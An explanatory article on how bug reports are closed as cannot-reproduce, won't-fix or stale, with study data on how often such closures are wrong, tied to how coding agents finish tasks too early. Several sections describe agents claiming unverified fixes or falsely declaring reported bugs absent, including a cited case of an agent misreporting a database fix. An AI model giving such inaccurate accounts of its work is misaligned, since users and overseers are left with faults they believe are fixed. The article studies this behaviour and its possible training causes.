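# Cannot-reproduce issue closures and premature task completion by coding agents

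## How bug reports are closed, and what a coding agent does with one

A bug report is a written account of a fault in software. Users and developers file bug reports in an issue tracker, a database that stores each report and the discussion about it, and a report stays open until somebody closes it. Maintainers, the people who run a project, close reports when the fault has been fixed, but also when they could not make it happen, when the reporter stopped answering, or when they have decided to leave the software as it is. In Bugzilla, the tracker Mozilla uses for its Firefox browser, the label for a fault that nobody could make happen is WORKSFORME.

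Coding agents now handle some bug reports. A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly reads files, runs commands and edits code until it ends the task itself. These agents sometimes claim to have fixed a bug they never observed, or claim that a reported bug does not exist when it does. They may have learned this from public issue trackers, which are the kind of text that developers collect to train models. The main alternative explanations are the rewards used in training and the instructions that agents receive.

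### One report, from filing to closure

In an invented example, a user in Berlin exports a month from her calendar program as a CSV file (a table in plain text) and finds an appointment missing. Her report gives the program's version, her operating system and the steps to reproduce the fault: create an event at 02:30 on Sunday 25 October 2026, choose "Export to CSV", open the file. She expected a row for the event and found none. She leaves out her time zone because she has no reason to think it matters, but the fault depends on it. German clocks go back from 03:00 to 02:00 that night, so 02:30 happens twice, and the export code drops any event whose time it cannot match to a single moment.

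On Mozilla's tracker, such a report can start as UNCONFIRMED, which Mozilla's *Bug Statuses* defines as not yet validated by anyone. The next step is triage, the sorting of new reports. WebKit's *Bug Life Cycle*, a browser engine's guide, asks the triager to check whether an earlier report has the same cause, whether the problem lies in WebKit, and whether the fault seems to be absent from the latest sources. An older copy of the guide lets a report advance to NEW if the triager can reproduce it on the latest sources, "or otherwise has enough information", so even a careful project does not always require reproduction.

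Reproduction means making the reported failure occur by running the software under stated conditions. The calendar project's triager follows the steps on a Windows laptop set to UTC, which has no clock changes. The row appears in the file, and it appears again when he tries the newest build. He writes "works for me" and sets the report to RESOLVED with the resolution WORKSFORME, which is a cannot-reproduce closure. Everything he wrote is true, but the fault is still in the program. He also met the standard in a short definition on the Mozilla wiki, which requires attempts "on the reported hardware and OS", but neither he nor the reporter knew to mention the condition that mattered.

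After a Mozilla bug report is resolved, quality-assurance staff can check the resolution and mark it VERIFIED, and anyone with new information can get the report REOPENED. Mozilla's example of reopening is a WORKSFORME bug that becomes reproducible once more information arrives. Both are uncommon. *Characterizing Bug Workflows in Mozilla Firefox*, by Rocha, de Oliveira and colleagues, traced the 13,564 reports filed for Firefox in 2015. About 10% of the reports that reached RESOLVED went on to VERIFIED, and about 86% stayed at RESOLVED. Of the reports that began as UNCONFIRMED, about 64% went straight to RESOLVED, in a median of six days, without anyone confirming them or taking them on.

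### What each closing label asserts

Some labels are claims about the software that somebody else could check, while others record a decision or a fact about the report. The table lists the main Bugzilla resolutions as Mozilla defines them, and then the reasons GitHub offers for closing an issue.

| Label | Meaning | What the closer commits to |
|---|---|---|
| FIXED | A tested fix is in the source code | A fact about the software |
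| DUPLICATE | Another report describes exactly the same problem | A fact about two reports |
| INVALID (NOTABUG on some trackers) | The behaviour is not a bug | A judgement about how the software ought to behave |
| WORKSFORME | All attempts at reproduction failed and the code offers no clue; or the bug once occurred and no longer does | A fact about the attempts; or a fact about the software |
| INCOMPLETE | The report is too vague, or the evidence too thin, to tell whether the bug is present | A fact about the report only |
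| WONTFIX | The bug is real and the project will never fix it | A decision, plus an admission that the bug exists |
| GitHub: completed | The default reason | Depends on the comments |
| GitHub: not planned | The project plans no work on the issue | A decision |
| GitHub: duplicate | Another issue covers it | A fact about two issues |

Triagers have long distinguished between facts and decisions. In one Mozilla discussion, a contributor separated grounds that can be checked, such as a fault repaired before the report came in, from cases that need a decision, and described WONTFIX as an executive decision. In wider use, a won't-fix closure does not always mean that maintainers accept that the fault exists. They can decline to act on a report they never tested, and some projects have a bot close reports as stale after a set time without activity.

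WORKSFORME has two meanings. In *"A Bug's Life Cycle" is misleading about WORKSFORME vs FIXED*, Mozilla contributor jruderman pointed out that the documentation reserved the label for failed attempts to reproduce a bug, while people also used it for bugs that had clearly existed but disappeared for unknown reasons. One participant objected that the label implies the reporter's steps were not good enough, which is unfair when everyone knows the bug was real. Another wanted to reserve FIXED for bugs with a known patch, so that developers could go back and examine the ones that had merely disappeared. Mozilla resolved the issue by including both meanings in the definition. In a separate Mozilla thread, someone proposed the labels NOLONGEREXISTS and FIXEDBYUNKNOWN for similar cases, and a maintainer closed the proposal as WORKSFORME.

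WORKSFORME will probably remain ambiguous. Mozilla's *BMO/Resolution Proposal* considered splitting the label and observed that nobody would go back through tens of thousands of old bugs to decide which new label applied. The same page surveyed 17 Bugzilla installations and found that 16 offered WORKSFORME, some alongside blunter labels such as Novell's NORESPONSE or Facebook's NEEDS_REPRO. Two older labels, LATER and REMIND, had disappeared from Bugzilla because they encouraged people to mark unresolved bugs as resolved. About one in ten of the Firefox reports that Rocha and colleagues traced were closed as WORKSFORME, but such a count includes both faults that nobody managed to see and faults that had gone, so it cannot serve as a count of mistakes.

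GitHub records less about why an issue was closed. GitHub (2022) introduced two close reasons, "complete" (the default) and "not planned", and GitHub (2024) added "duplicate" in a public preview. Choosing a reason is optional, according to GitHub's *Closing an issue*. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for issues*, the reference for programs that read or change issues, lists the permitted values as completed, not_planned, duplicate, reopened and null, none of which means "could not reproduce". If the Berlin user had filed her report on GitHub, the triager's closure would appear as "not planned" or, if he kept the default, as "completed", the same as a fixed bug.

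Even when an issue is marked "completed" because of a real fix, it may have been closed before the fix was tested. By default, GitHub closes an issue when a maintainer merges a linked pull request, that is, accepts a proposed code change into the project. Since 2025 projects have been able to switch this off because, according to GitHub's *Users can now choose whether merging linked pull requests automatically closes the issue* (2025), many teams still have testing or validation to do after the merge. Anyone who wants to find cannot-reproduce closures on GitHub, whether to count them or to remove them from a training set, has to read the comments.

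### The same report in the hands of an agent

The Berlin report could go to a coding agent, which consists of a model and a harness, the program around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and working environment. Bolin (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* how the harness of the company's Codex agent works. It first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools, a description of the environment and the user's request. The model then produces either a tool call, such as a shell command, or a message to the user. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message without calling a tool, which ends the turn.

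A good run on the calendar bug might go like this. The agent reads the report, searches the code for "csv" and opens the export function. It writes and runs a short script that creates an event at 02:30 on the date in question and exports it. It then edits the function, runs the script again, runs the project's tests, and finishes with a work report, its own account of what it did and established.

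The loop doesn't require the agent to run the script before the edit, or at all. As Bolin describes it, the loop also has no step where the harness compares the closing message with the earlier outputs. The turn ends with that message whether the agent reports a repair or a failure. The message can also be a question, so the agent, like the triager, could have asked "which time zone are you in?" In long sessions, when the conversation exceeds a set limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, and the agent may then be writing its work report from a condensed history of its tests.

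### Where a model's habits can come from

A model passes through several kinds of training before anyone puts it in a harness, and each could leave a habit behind.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. Developers collect web pages, books and source code, then adjust the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. For a model trained on many tracker threads, "cannot reproduce, closing" is a likely continuation of a vague bug report. Such threads include the verdict but often leave out the maintainer's attempt to reproduce the bug, if there was one. The corpus imitation explanation is that a model behaves as it does because its training text contains people behaving that way.

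Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, some written by people and the rest generated by other models. For a coding agent, an example can be the full record of a task, with the commands, their output and the closing message. If the examples include claims of success with no test run, the model can learn to make such claims too. It would be hard to tell from the agent's behavior whether it learned this from the fine-tuning examples or from issue trackers.

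In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. An outcome reward is a score based on the final result, such as whether tests pass, and not on the steps or the report. For bug repair, a natural basis for this reward is a fail-to-pass test, which fails on the faulty code and passes once someone has repaired the fault. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the builders of SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks for evaluating agents, obtained such tests. They collected merged pull requests from Python projects on GitHub and kept those that resolved an issue, changed a test file, and had at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. Human engineers removed tasks with unclear issues or overly strict tests.

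Every task this procedure produces contains a real fault, so "I cannot reproduce this" is never the right answer, and a score computed from the tests doesn't depend on what the agent wrote about its work. Gloaguen and colleagues say that most reinforcement learning tasks require a change, and that this is the likely source of what they call action bias, the tendency to change code even when no change is needed. They measured the bias, but their explanation of its origin is conjecture because they tested finished models and didn't train any themselves.

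### Two ways to finish too early

Premature completion means ending a task as solved when the agent's own records do not establish that it is. An agent could do this with the Berlin report in two quite different ways.

Suppose the agent reads the export function, guesses that a comma in the event's title breaks the row, and adds quotation marks around the title. It runs the existing tests, which passed before the edit and still pass, and reports that the export now works. This is an unverified fix claim, a statement that a bug is fixed without evidence that the failure occurred before the change and not after it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case. A user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to set up the tables and wrote that they would now exist before other parts of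 the program queried them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent reexamined its setup routine only after the user objected, and found that the routine discarded every chunk of database commands because each chunk began with a comment. The agent had changed the code as it said, but one restart would have exposed the failure.

Or suppose the agent does write its script, runs it in an environment set to UTC, sees the row, and reports that the bug does not occur in the current version. This is a false absence claim, a statement that a reported bug is absent or already fixed when it is still present. The agent could have made the same claim with less effort by finding an old change titled "fix CSV export" in the project's history and assuming it fixed the bug.

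Only the false absence claim closely resembles a "works for me" closure like the triager's, and both involve the wrong time zone. The unverified fix claim is more like an issue that GitHub closes on a merge before anyone has checked the result. An agent that skips reproduction can make either claim, but it can also make a false absence claim after an honest attempt to reproduce the bug under the wrong conditions.

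Unverified fix claims and false absence claims also call for different evidence. An unverified fix claim may be true by luck, and a reader can identify it from the agent's records alone. A false absence claim is false by definition, so a researcher needs to know independently whether the fault is there to count such claims. Abstention, which means submitting no change to executable code, is a separate measure. It is right if the bug is gone and wrong if it remains, but a researcher can't tell from abstention alone what the agent told the user.

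To test whether tracker text causes either behaviour, researchers could train two models in the same way, except that one model's pretraining text would leave out the cannot-reproduce closures. They would then give both models the same bug reports, some about live faults and some about faults already repaired, and count each kind of claim separately, since the two may have different causes. If the behaviour comes from imitating the corpus, the two models' counts should differ. If they barely differed, the rewards and the instructions would be more likely causes. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Instructions are easier to test because researchers can change them without training a model. Gloaguen and colleagues found that rewording the instructions considerably changed how often agents edited code that was already correct. Instructions are therefore a cause of at least that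 habit, but the finding does not show what causes an agent's behaviour when the prompt contains only the bug report.

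## What a "works for me" closure rests on, and how often it is wrong

What a model could learn from tracker text depends partly on how often the closures in it are right. A model that copies maintainers who write "works for me" could repeat their verdict without investigating the bug, and if those maintainers are often wrong, it would also be learning from many false verdicts. Among the tens of thousands of these closures that researchers have examined, about 2% were later proved wrong, but there are good reasons to think the true error rate is higher.

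### The definition

Under Mozilla's original definition of WORKSFORME, the closer should look for clues in the code as well as try to reproduce the bug. Running the program only tests the circumstances the triager thought of, and the code can reveal one he missed. The triager in the Berlin example ran the steps but never opened the export function. If he had, he would have seen that it drops events with ambiguous times, which would have given him a reason to ask about time zones. Someone who reads the report later can't tell from the WORKSFORME label whether anyone looked at the code.

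The label's second meaning, for bugs that once occurred but no longer do, came out of bug 385520, which jruderman opened and Mozilla took about four years to close. The participants mostly disagreed about how to classify such bugs. One preferred to mark them as duplicates of the bug whose fix had resolved them, or as FIXED with a comment that nobody knew when or how they were fixed. Another used WORKSFORME so that the number of FIXED bugs would show how many patches people had written for each release. A third denied that the label insults reporters, since they often choose it themselves. Someone proposed new labels such as WORKSNOW, VANISHED or DISAPPEARED, but Mozilla did not adopt them. After Mozilla widened the definition, one participant complained that people had "perverted" the label to suit themselves.

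The wider definition adds that a vanished bug "was probably fixed in another bug". A developer can therefore use the label when he only guesses that the bug was fixed and hasn't found the fix. Developers also apply the label inconsistently. *Works For Me! Characterizing Non-reproducible Bug Reports* (Erfani Joorabchi, Mirzaaghaei and Mesbah, 2014) illustrates this with comments from Firefox. One developer wrote "works for me" on a report because he thought his own patch for another bug had fixed it. On a different report, a developer objected that WORKSFORME was the wrong resolution for a bug fixed by a patch for another bug.

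### How many reports end this way

Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues collected reports in August 2013 from five open-source projects and a mobile-app company in Vancouver. They left out duplicates, invalid reports, feature requests and unconfirmed reports. Among the rest, they counted every report ever resolved as non-reproducible, even if the resolution changed later.

| Project | Reports | Non-reproducible at least once | Share | Of these, later marked FIXED |
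|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 65,408 | 18,516 | 28% | 1% |
| Eclipse (programming environment) | 65,475 | 8,189 | 13% | 4% |
| MediaWiki (the software behind Wikipedia) | 9,335 | 1,125 | 12% | 9% |
| Moodle (teaching platform) | 22,175 | 2,503 | 11% | 5% |
| Firefox for Android | 7,902 | 1,148 | 15% | 3% |
| The company's products | 18,024 | 643 | 4% | 17% |
| All six | 188,319 | 32,124 | 17% | 3% |

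Firefox supplied more than half of the non-reproducible reports, and without that project their overall share falls from 17% to 11%. The share also depends on which reports are excluded. Rocha and colleagues found that about one in ten Firefox reports from 2015 ended as WORKSFORME, but they started from all reports filed that year, including duplicates and unconfirmed ones.

Non-reproducible reports stayed active for an average of 396 days, compared with 313 for other reports, and the medians were 154 and 40 days. Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues suggest this is because developers don't want to be responsible if the bug turns out to be real, or because they hope for better information. But they usually measured from filing to the last update, so a stray comment long after closure counts as activity. Both groups had a median of three comments, though some non-reproducible reports drew far more,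 such as an Eclipse report on which 28 people wrote 62 comments about how to reproduce the problem.

About 68% of the non-reproducible reports went straight from their initial status to that resolution. Some of these closures involved no attempt to reproduce the bug, because Firefox's tracker automatically gave the same label to inactive reports.

### Why nobody could make the failure occur

To find out why reproduction failed, Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues read 1,643 of the reports with their discussions and gave each one a main cause:

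- **Interbug dependencies (45%).** Another change had already cured the fault, whether or not anybody knew which change.
- **Environmental differences (24%).** The failure depended on something on the reporter's side, such as a browser extension, cached data, the operating system or the network.
- **Insufficient information (14%).** The developers needed a test case, exact steps or other details that they did not have.
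- **Conflicting expectations (12%).** The program worked as designed and the reporter expected something else.
- **Non-deterministic behaviour (3%).** The failure came and went under what looked like the same conditions.
- **Other (2%).** These were often mistakes by the reporter.

So in nearly half of the sample, the reported problem had probably stopped happening. These reports fit the wider definition of WORKSFORME but not the strict one used in the paper. The percentages are rough because one author did the final sorting, using rules the team had worked out together, and because the sample was uneven. It included all 643 reports from the company but only 200 from each open-source project, so the company supplied 39% of the sample but only 2% of all non-reproducible reports.

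Rahman, Khomh and Castelluccio (2021) repeated the exercise with newer reports in *Why are Some Bugs Non-Reproducible?* and extended it in *Works for Me! Cannot Reproduce*. They read 576 reports labelled WORKSFORME: 250 on Firefox's core components from the two years to December 2019, and all 326 on Eclipse's Java tools from the five years to the same date. From each discussion they noted the reasons the bug could not be reproduced, then grouped similar reasons into eleven factors. About a quarter of the reports had more than one factor.

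| Factor | Firefox | Eclipse | Closest category from 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate of a bug that is probably fixed already | 26.8% | 31.3% | Interbug dependencies (45%) |
| False positive, such as a missing feature or a wrong setting | 4.6% | 21.7% | None |
| Intermittent bug | 26.2% | 2.6% | Non-deterministic behaviour (3%) |
| Missing information | 1.5% | 13.8% | Insufficient information (14%) |
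| Ambiguous specifications | 5.2% | 9.4% | Conflicting expectations (12%) |
| Performance regression | 8.5% | 1.8% | None |
| Lack of cooperation | 4.0% | 3.7% | None |
| Memory misuse | 4.9% | 1.0% | None |
| Third-party defect | 1.8% | 2.4% | Environmental differences (24%) |
| Restricted security access | 4.3% | 0% | None |
| Touch and gestures | 2.4% | 0% | None |
| Miscellaneous | 9.8% | 12.5% | Other (2%) |

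Each column adds up to about 100% even though many reports had several factors, so the percentages appear to be shares of all factors assigned, not of reports. In both studies, the largest group is faults that someone had probably already fixed. The share of environmental causes drops sharply partly because Rahman and colleagues listed some of them separately, such as failures that need a touch screen, a paid account or an old laptop with little memory.

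Intermittent bugs account for about a quarter of the factors in Firefox's core, which includes the graphics, media playback and JavaScript engines, but under 3% in Eclipse. This difference is harder to explain away. A single clean run is very weak evidence for such bugs, so the value of a WORKSFORME closure must vary widely between projects.

Rahman and colleagues then surveyed 13 professional developers, four of them from Mozilla. Twelve agreed that missing information makes bugs hard to reproduce, and nine agreed about touch and gestures, the factor with the least support. The sample is small for percentages, and the survey presented the findings before asking for a yes or no, which encourages agreement.

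Developers say that if a duplicate bug no longer occurs in the latest release, they may close the report as WORKSFORME without looking for the patch. They give intermittent bugs a low priority and eventually close them if nobody encounters the failure again for a period such as twelve weeks. When a report lacks information, they ask for steps or a screen recording, and close it as WONTFIX if none arrives within about two weeks. Some failed reproductions are therefore labelled WONTFIX, which by Mozilla's definition means that the bug is real.

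Rahman and colleagues also trained classifiers to distinguish WORKSFORME reports from FIXED ones, using 17 features such as the component, the priority, the number of attachments and the readability of the text. On 1,990 reports, their best model, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reached 83.6% precision and recall. The most informative feature was whether the person assigned to repair the bug had also reported it. That was true of 43.5% of the fixed reports in the smaller, original dataset and 3.5% of the others. Attachments were also informative, since 51% of the fixed reports had one, compared with 29% of the others.

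The authors infer that people involved in a project file reports that are easier to reproduce. But the same pattern would appear if developers often file reports about faults they already plan to fix, and attach material as they work. Because the classifier was trained to predict only the final labels, it can predict whether a report will be closed as WORKSFORME, but not whether the fault is still in the program.

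### How many closures were wrong

None of these researchers reran the closed reports to see whether the failures would occur. The closest they came to measuring an error rate was tracking what happened to the reports later. In the 2014 study, developers eventually marked 3% of the non-reproducible reports as FIXED. Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues read 120 of these, 20 from each project, and found that in about 66% someone had reproduced the bug and fixed it in the code. The other 34% had no patch attached, so FIXED was the wrong label. The researchers therefore estimated that about 2% of all non-reproducible reports (66% of 3%) were later reproduced and fixed in the code.

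The successful repairs often began with a detail missing from the first report. An Eclipse developer recognised a bug as valid after the reporter described it more precisely, and he could then trigger it by clicking "Apply" several times. A Firefox failure came from one address in the browsing history that a user had imported from Internet Explorer, so most people never saw it. In a third case, the reporter himself thought the problem was gone because his system had automatically loaded a networking module that hid the fault. The failure returned whenever the module was absent.

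The 2% only includes closures that somebody revisited, so a false closure that everyone forgot counts as correct. The last column of the first table suggests that this matters, because developers at the company later marked 17% of their non-reproducible reports as FIXED, against 1% for Firefox. The authors suggest that a company puts more effort into hard bugs because it has more at stake. Its reports may also have been better, since many came from its own testers. Either way, the rate of later repair depends on who looks again as well as on how often the first verdict was wrong.

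The causes give a rough idea of how high the error rate could be. Environmental differences, insufficient information and non-deterministic behaviour account for 41% of the 2014 sample, and in those cases failing to reproduce the fault is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. But many of these cases were not faults in the product. In one, Firefox worked again after the user removed and reinstalled his extensions. Some of the supposedly fixed bugs in the 45% group may also have survived, because the developer only guessed that another patch had fixed them. The share of wrong closures is therefore probably well above 2% and below one half, and these studies don't support a narrower range.

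In *Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Reopened* (2012), Zimmermann, Nagappan and colleagues asked Microsoft employees with long experience of Windows bugs why a report might be reopened several times before the bug was fixed. When they sorted the 358 answers by theme, the largest group concerned bugs that were difficult to reproduce. One respondent explained that developers begin with "a simple repro attempt" and pay more attention if the reporter comes back. Another complained that some developers hardly try and push the work back to the testers.

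The survey asked only about bugs that somebody eventually fixed, so it shows how false closures happen but not how often. Zimmermann and colleagues also analysed the Windows bug database, but had to keep the absolute reopening rates confidential. Bugs that customers found were 1.33 times as likely to be reopened as the average bug in Windows Vista, and 1.12 times as likely in Windows 7. In Vista, reports that went first to somebody in another country were reopened 1.52 times as often as those that stayed with the person who filed them.

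In the database, reports from first-time reporters and people who had never had a bug fixed were reopened less often than those from reporters with a modest record of success. The study's suggested explanation is that these people lack the confidence to argue. If so, their silence doesn't mean they agree with the closure, and they are the least likely to get a second look even though they need one most.

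Outside Microsoft, most reopenings have little to do with reproduction. In *Revisiting reopened bugs in open source software systems*, Tagra, Zhang and colleagues (2022) collected 25,376 reopened bugs (about 6% of the total) and 388,404 never-reopened bugs from the Apache projects' tracker. They read 370 of the reopened bugs and found four kinds of reason for reopening. Trouble with patches was the most common, and incorrect assessment by a developer was another. 24% of the bugs were reopened only so that someone could edit a field in the report. A project's reopening rate is therefore a poor measure of its false WORKSFORME closures.

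Attempts to predict which closures will fail have had limited success. Tagra and colleagues tried seven kinds of model on 47 projects and got acceptable results in 16. They used a modest threshold, counting a result as acceptable if the model ranked a reopened bug above one that had stayed closed in at least 70% of comparisons. Goyal and Sardana (2017), in *NRFixer*, tried the narrower task of predicting which non-reproducible bugs developers would later fix, using Firefox and Eclipse reports from the 2014 data. Their model was right about 70% of the time for Firefox and 66% for Eclipse, and adding a measure of the comments' emotional tone improved the results by a few points.

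That would not help a maintainer much, because later repairs are rare. Suppose a model catches 70% of the bugs that developers will later fix and wrongly flags 30% of the rest. If developers later fix 3% of the closed bugs, only about 7% of the flagged reports would be worth reopening. Goyal and Sardana also suggest that some developers may mark bugs as non-reproducible through negligence or to reduce their workload, but they did not measure this.

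### What a failed attempt proves

A failed attempt to reproduce a bug is stronger evidence against the report when the attempt was more likely to expose a real bug. Suppose a report is 80% likely to describe a real bug, and an attempt exposes a real bug half the time. Out of 100 such reports, 80 are real, and attempts fail on 40 of them. Attempts also fail on the 20 reports without a real bug. Of the 60 failed attempts, 40 concern real bugs, so one failure only lowers the probability that a bug is real from 80% to about 67%.

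In general, if p is the probability of a real bug before the attempt and d is the chance that the attempt exposes a real one, the probability after a failure is p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p). With p at 80%, the result changes considerably with d:

| Chance that an attempt exposes a real bug | Probability of a real bug after one failure | After three independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 74% |
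| 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 90% | 29% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 4% | Practically zero |

A quick attempt with vague steps belongs near the top of the table, where failing to reproduce the bug barely changes the probability that it is real. A single failed attempt would bring that probability below 5% only if the attempt had a nearly 99% chance of exposing a real bug.

The starting probability that a report describes a real bug also matters. Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues cite Herzig, Just and Zeller, who examined more than 7,000 bug reports in five open-source projects and found that 33.8% were not about bugs. If the starting probability is about 66% instead of 80%, one failed attempt that had an even chance of reproducing a real bug lowers it to about one half. A maintainer on a project with many mistaken reports can reasonably give up sooner than one whose reports come from professional testers.

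Checking for an intermittent bug takes repeated runs. If a bug causes a failure in 5% of runs, a developer who runs the program 20 times has a 36% chance of seeing no failure (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). Bringing that chance below 5% takes 59 runs, or 299 if the failure appears in only 1% of runs. The number of runs needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate.

These figures give the chance of seeing only clean runs if the bug exists, which is easy to confuse with the chance that the bug exists after only clean runs. If a report was initially 80% likely to be real, that probability falls to 59% after 20 clean runs, 16% after 59, and below 5% after 85.

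This reasoning assumes that each run is an independent chance to see the failure, which is often untrue. Suppose the calendar bug appears every time on a machine with a suitable time zone and never on any other, and that the triager's laptop had an even chance of being suitable. His first failure to reproduce the bug lowers the probability that it is real from 80% to 67%. A thousand more runs would leave it at 67%, because they all use the same time zone. He would learn more from changing the time zone once. A coding agent that reruns its script in an unchanged environment has the same problem.

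The most convincing way to show that an attempt could have exposed the failure is to make it do so once. If the steps produce the failure in the version the reporter used, but not in the latest version on the same machine, then d is close to 100% for the second test, at least for a bug that appears every time. The developer can then say with some confidence that the bug is gone, even if he can't find the patch that fixed it. Many closures lack this comparison. For example, an Eclipse developer closed one report because he remembered fixing the bug and it didn't happen in the current source. He was probably right, but he was relying mostly on his memory.

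### When closing is reasonable

Maintainers have good reason to close reports on weaker evidence than this. A study by Chaparro and others, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found that about 49% of bug reports contain no steps to reproduce the fault and 65% do not describe the correct behaviour. A developer who receives such a report has to guess what to try. Spending one extra hour on each of the 18,516 non-reproducible Firefox reports would have taken more than nine years of full-time work. Much of that time would have gone to faults already fixed or to behaviour the developers intended.

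A closed issue can also be reopened. The Microsoft respondent's practice of making a low-effort first attempt and a serious second one makes sense if reporters with real bugs come back. It fails when they don't know that they can object, or when the closing comment gives them nothing to respond to. *Issue Tracking Ecosystems*, a 2025 catalogue of tracker practices, recommends a "Stable Closed State" and includes failure to reproduce among the causes of reopening, but it lists the process for achieving that state as unknown.

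Some faults also justify more effort because wrongly dismissing them would do serious harm. Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues recall a flaw that let anyone post on other Facebook users' walls. The man who found it reported it to Facebook, whose engineers replied that the report lacked enough technical information for them to act on. He then demonstrated the flaw in public. Even when such a report is quite unlikely to be real, it can warrant several more attempts to reproduce the fault.

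A WORKSFORME closure is well founded when the attempt to reproduce the bug would probably have shown the failure if the bug were still there. For an ordinary bug, the developer should have matched the reporter's version and environment as closely as the report allowed, followed usable steps, and looked at the relevant code. For an intermittent bug, the developer should also have run the steps enough times to expect a failure at the rate the reporter described. For a bug that has disappeared, the developer should have seen the failure in the old version first, or found the change that removed it.

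When the developer could not do these things, closing the report may still be a sensible use of time, but the closure only records that a weak attempt to reproduce the bug failed. Mozilla's INCOMPLETE label fits that situation better because it implies nothing about whether the bug is present. A comment listing the conditions tried would help under any label. If the triager had written "tested on Windows with the clock set to UTC", the user in Berlin might have noticed the difference.

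## Won't-fix decisions and automatic closure of inactive reports

A WORKSFORME closure normally implies that somebody looked for the bug. Maintainers can decide not to fix a bug, and close the report as won't-fix, without running the program. Bots close reports as stale after some weeks without new comments, and they never run the program. Neither kind of closure is evidence that the bug is absent.

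### What maintainers decline to fix

Most won't-fix closures on GitHub do not concern real bugs. Panichella, Canfora and Di Sorbo (2019), in *Won't We Fix this Issue?*, collected 6,330 closed issues from 279 popular projects written mostly in C#. Of these issues, 1,844 had a won't-fix label. Two of the authors read a random sample of 667 won't-fix issues and their discussions, and noted why users had opened them and what reasons developers gave for closing them. About 29% of the sample were bug reports, and most of the rest asked for new or better features.

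| Developers' reason for closing | Share of the 667 issues |
|---|---|
| The feature is unnecessary, irrelevant or already there | 53.7% |
| The report is mistaken or needs no separate repair | 21.4% |
| The proposed change is unwanted, or nobody has time for it | About 16% |
| The bug is real, but the developers will not fix it, or not now | 9.4% |
| Other | Under 1% |

Fewer than one in ten of these issues fit Mozilla's definition of WONTFIX, which requires a real bug. In the 63 cases where the bug was real, the developers mostly judged a repair impossible or too much work (52%) or the bug not critical (27%). In another 19%, they said they would fix it later. Even the mistaken reports include some real faults, because that group contains duplicates and problems already fixed in a newer version.

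Few issues in the C# sample were marked WONTFIX because developers couldn't reproduce them. One was "not replicable", and another 1.6% were difficult to fix or to replicate. The developers Rahman and colleagues surveyed use WONTFIX for reports without steps to reproduce, but missing steps aren't among the sample's 26 detailed reasons. Projects evidently use the label differently, and 42% of the issues in this sample came from one project, Microsoft's web framework ASP.NET MVC.

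A reader learns very little about a reported bug from the won't-fix label alone. Of the issues that users opened as bug reports, developers closed about a third because the behaviour was not a bug and 12% because a repair was impossible or too expensive.

Panichella and colleagues also tried to predict the won't-fix label from an issue's title and description. Their best model, a decision tree, scored 0.89 on the F-measure, which combines precision and recall, when they trained it on half the issues and tested it on the other half. Training on nine tenths of the issues at a time raised the score to 0.93. Both scores are averages across won't-fix and other issues, so they somewhat overstate how well the model identifies won't-fix issues. In the half-and-half test, it found 702 of 935 won't-fix issues (75%) and wrongly flagged 94 of the 2,230 others.

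The tree relied on words such as "make", "change" and "provide", which are typical of feature requests. The authors doubt that it would do as well on a sample with fewer requests. It mostly recognises feature requests, so its accuracy doesn't show that anyone can predict which bug reports are unfounded.

Predicting which real bugs a company will fix is harder. In *Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Fixed*, Guo, Zimmermann and colleagues (2010) trained a model on Windows Vista bugs and used it to predict fixes in Windows 7, with 68% precision and 64% recall. Microsoft was more likely to fix a bug if its reporter had a better reputation, or if the people handling it worked on the same team and near each other. Employees surveyed said the reporter's seniority and interpersonal skills also mattered.

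Some of this may be indirect, because people with good reputations may write clearer reports or find more serious bugs. But the distance between two engineers' offices helped predict whether Microsoft would fix a bug, even though it has no bearing on whether the bug exists.

Issues can also wait a long time for a decision. The won't-fix issues in the C# sample took 153 days to close on average, though the median was 43 days. Panichella and colleagues describe this as the time developers need to decide, but it must include long periods when nobody looked at the issue. Stale bots are meant to deal with such waiting.

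### How a stale bot works

GitHub released an app called Stale in 2017, and many projects adopted it. According to its GitHub marketplace page, *Stale*, the app labels an issue or pull request after a period of inactivity, 60 days by default, and can post a warning. Any update or comment removes the label. If there is no activity for another 7 days by default, the app closes the issue. It does this without judging the report, unlike the language models that some projects now use to close issues.

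Maintainers configure the app in a short settings file, where they can also list exempt labels. The app ignores any issue with one of these labels. One Apache project's file sets the first period to 60 days and the grace period to 14 days, lists "pinned" and "security" as exempt labels, and uses "wontfix" as the label for inactive issues.

Suppose the calendar project from the Berlin example used GitHub with these settings, and that somebody did work out the time zone problem:

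| Date | Event | State of the report |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 2 November 2026 | The user in Berlin files her report | Open |
| Monday 9 November | A user in Madrid names the time zone as the cause and posts a script that shows the missing row | Open |
| Tuesday 10 November | A maintainer runs the script and replies "Confirmed, thanks" | Open |
| Saturday 9 January 2027 | After 60 days without activity, the bot adds its label and a warning | Open, "wontfix" |
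| Saturday 23 January | After 14 more days, the bot closes the report | Closed, "wontfix" |

By 10 November the two users had supplied everything a developer needs. The maintainers had to act next, but the timer runs even when the users have nothing left to do. From 9 January the report also carries a label that normally marks a decision, although nobody has made one. Users are most likely to notice this fault when the clocks go back again on 31 October 2027, and by then the report will have been closed for nine months.

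The user in Berlin could have kept the report open by commenting. If she had written "still happens" on 20 January, the bot would have removed the label. Without another comment, it would have warned again on 21 March and closed the report on 4 April. Keeping the report open indefinitely would take about five such comments a year. A maintainer could have protected it permanently with the "pinned" label, but ordinary users generally can't add labels on GitHub, so the exemption depends on the same people whose lack of response started the timer.

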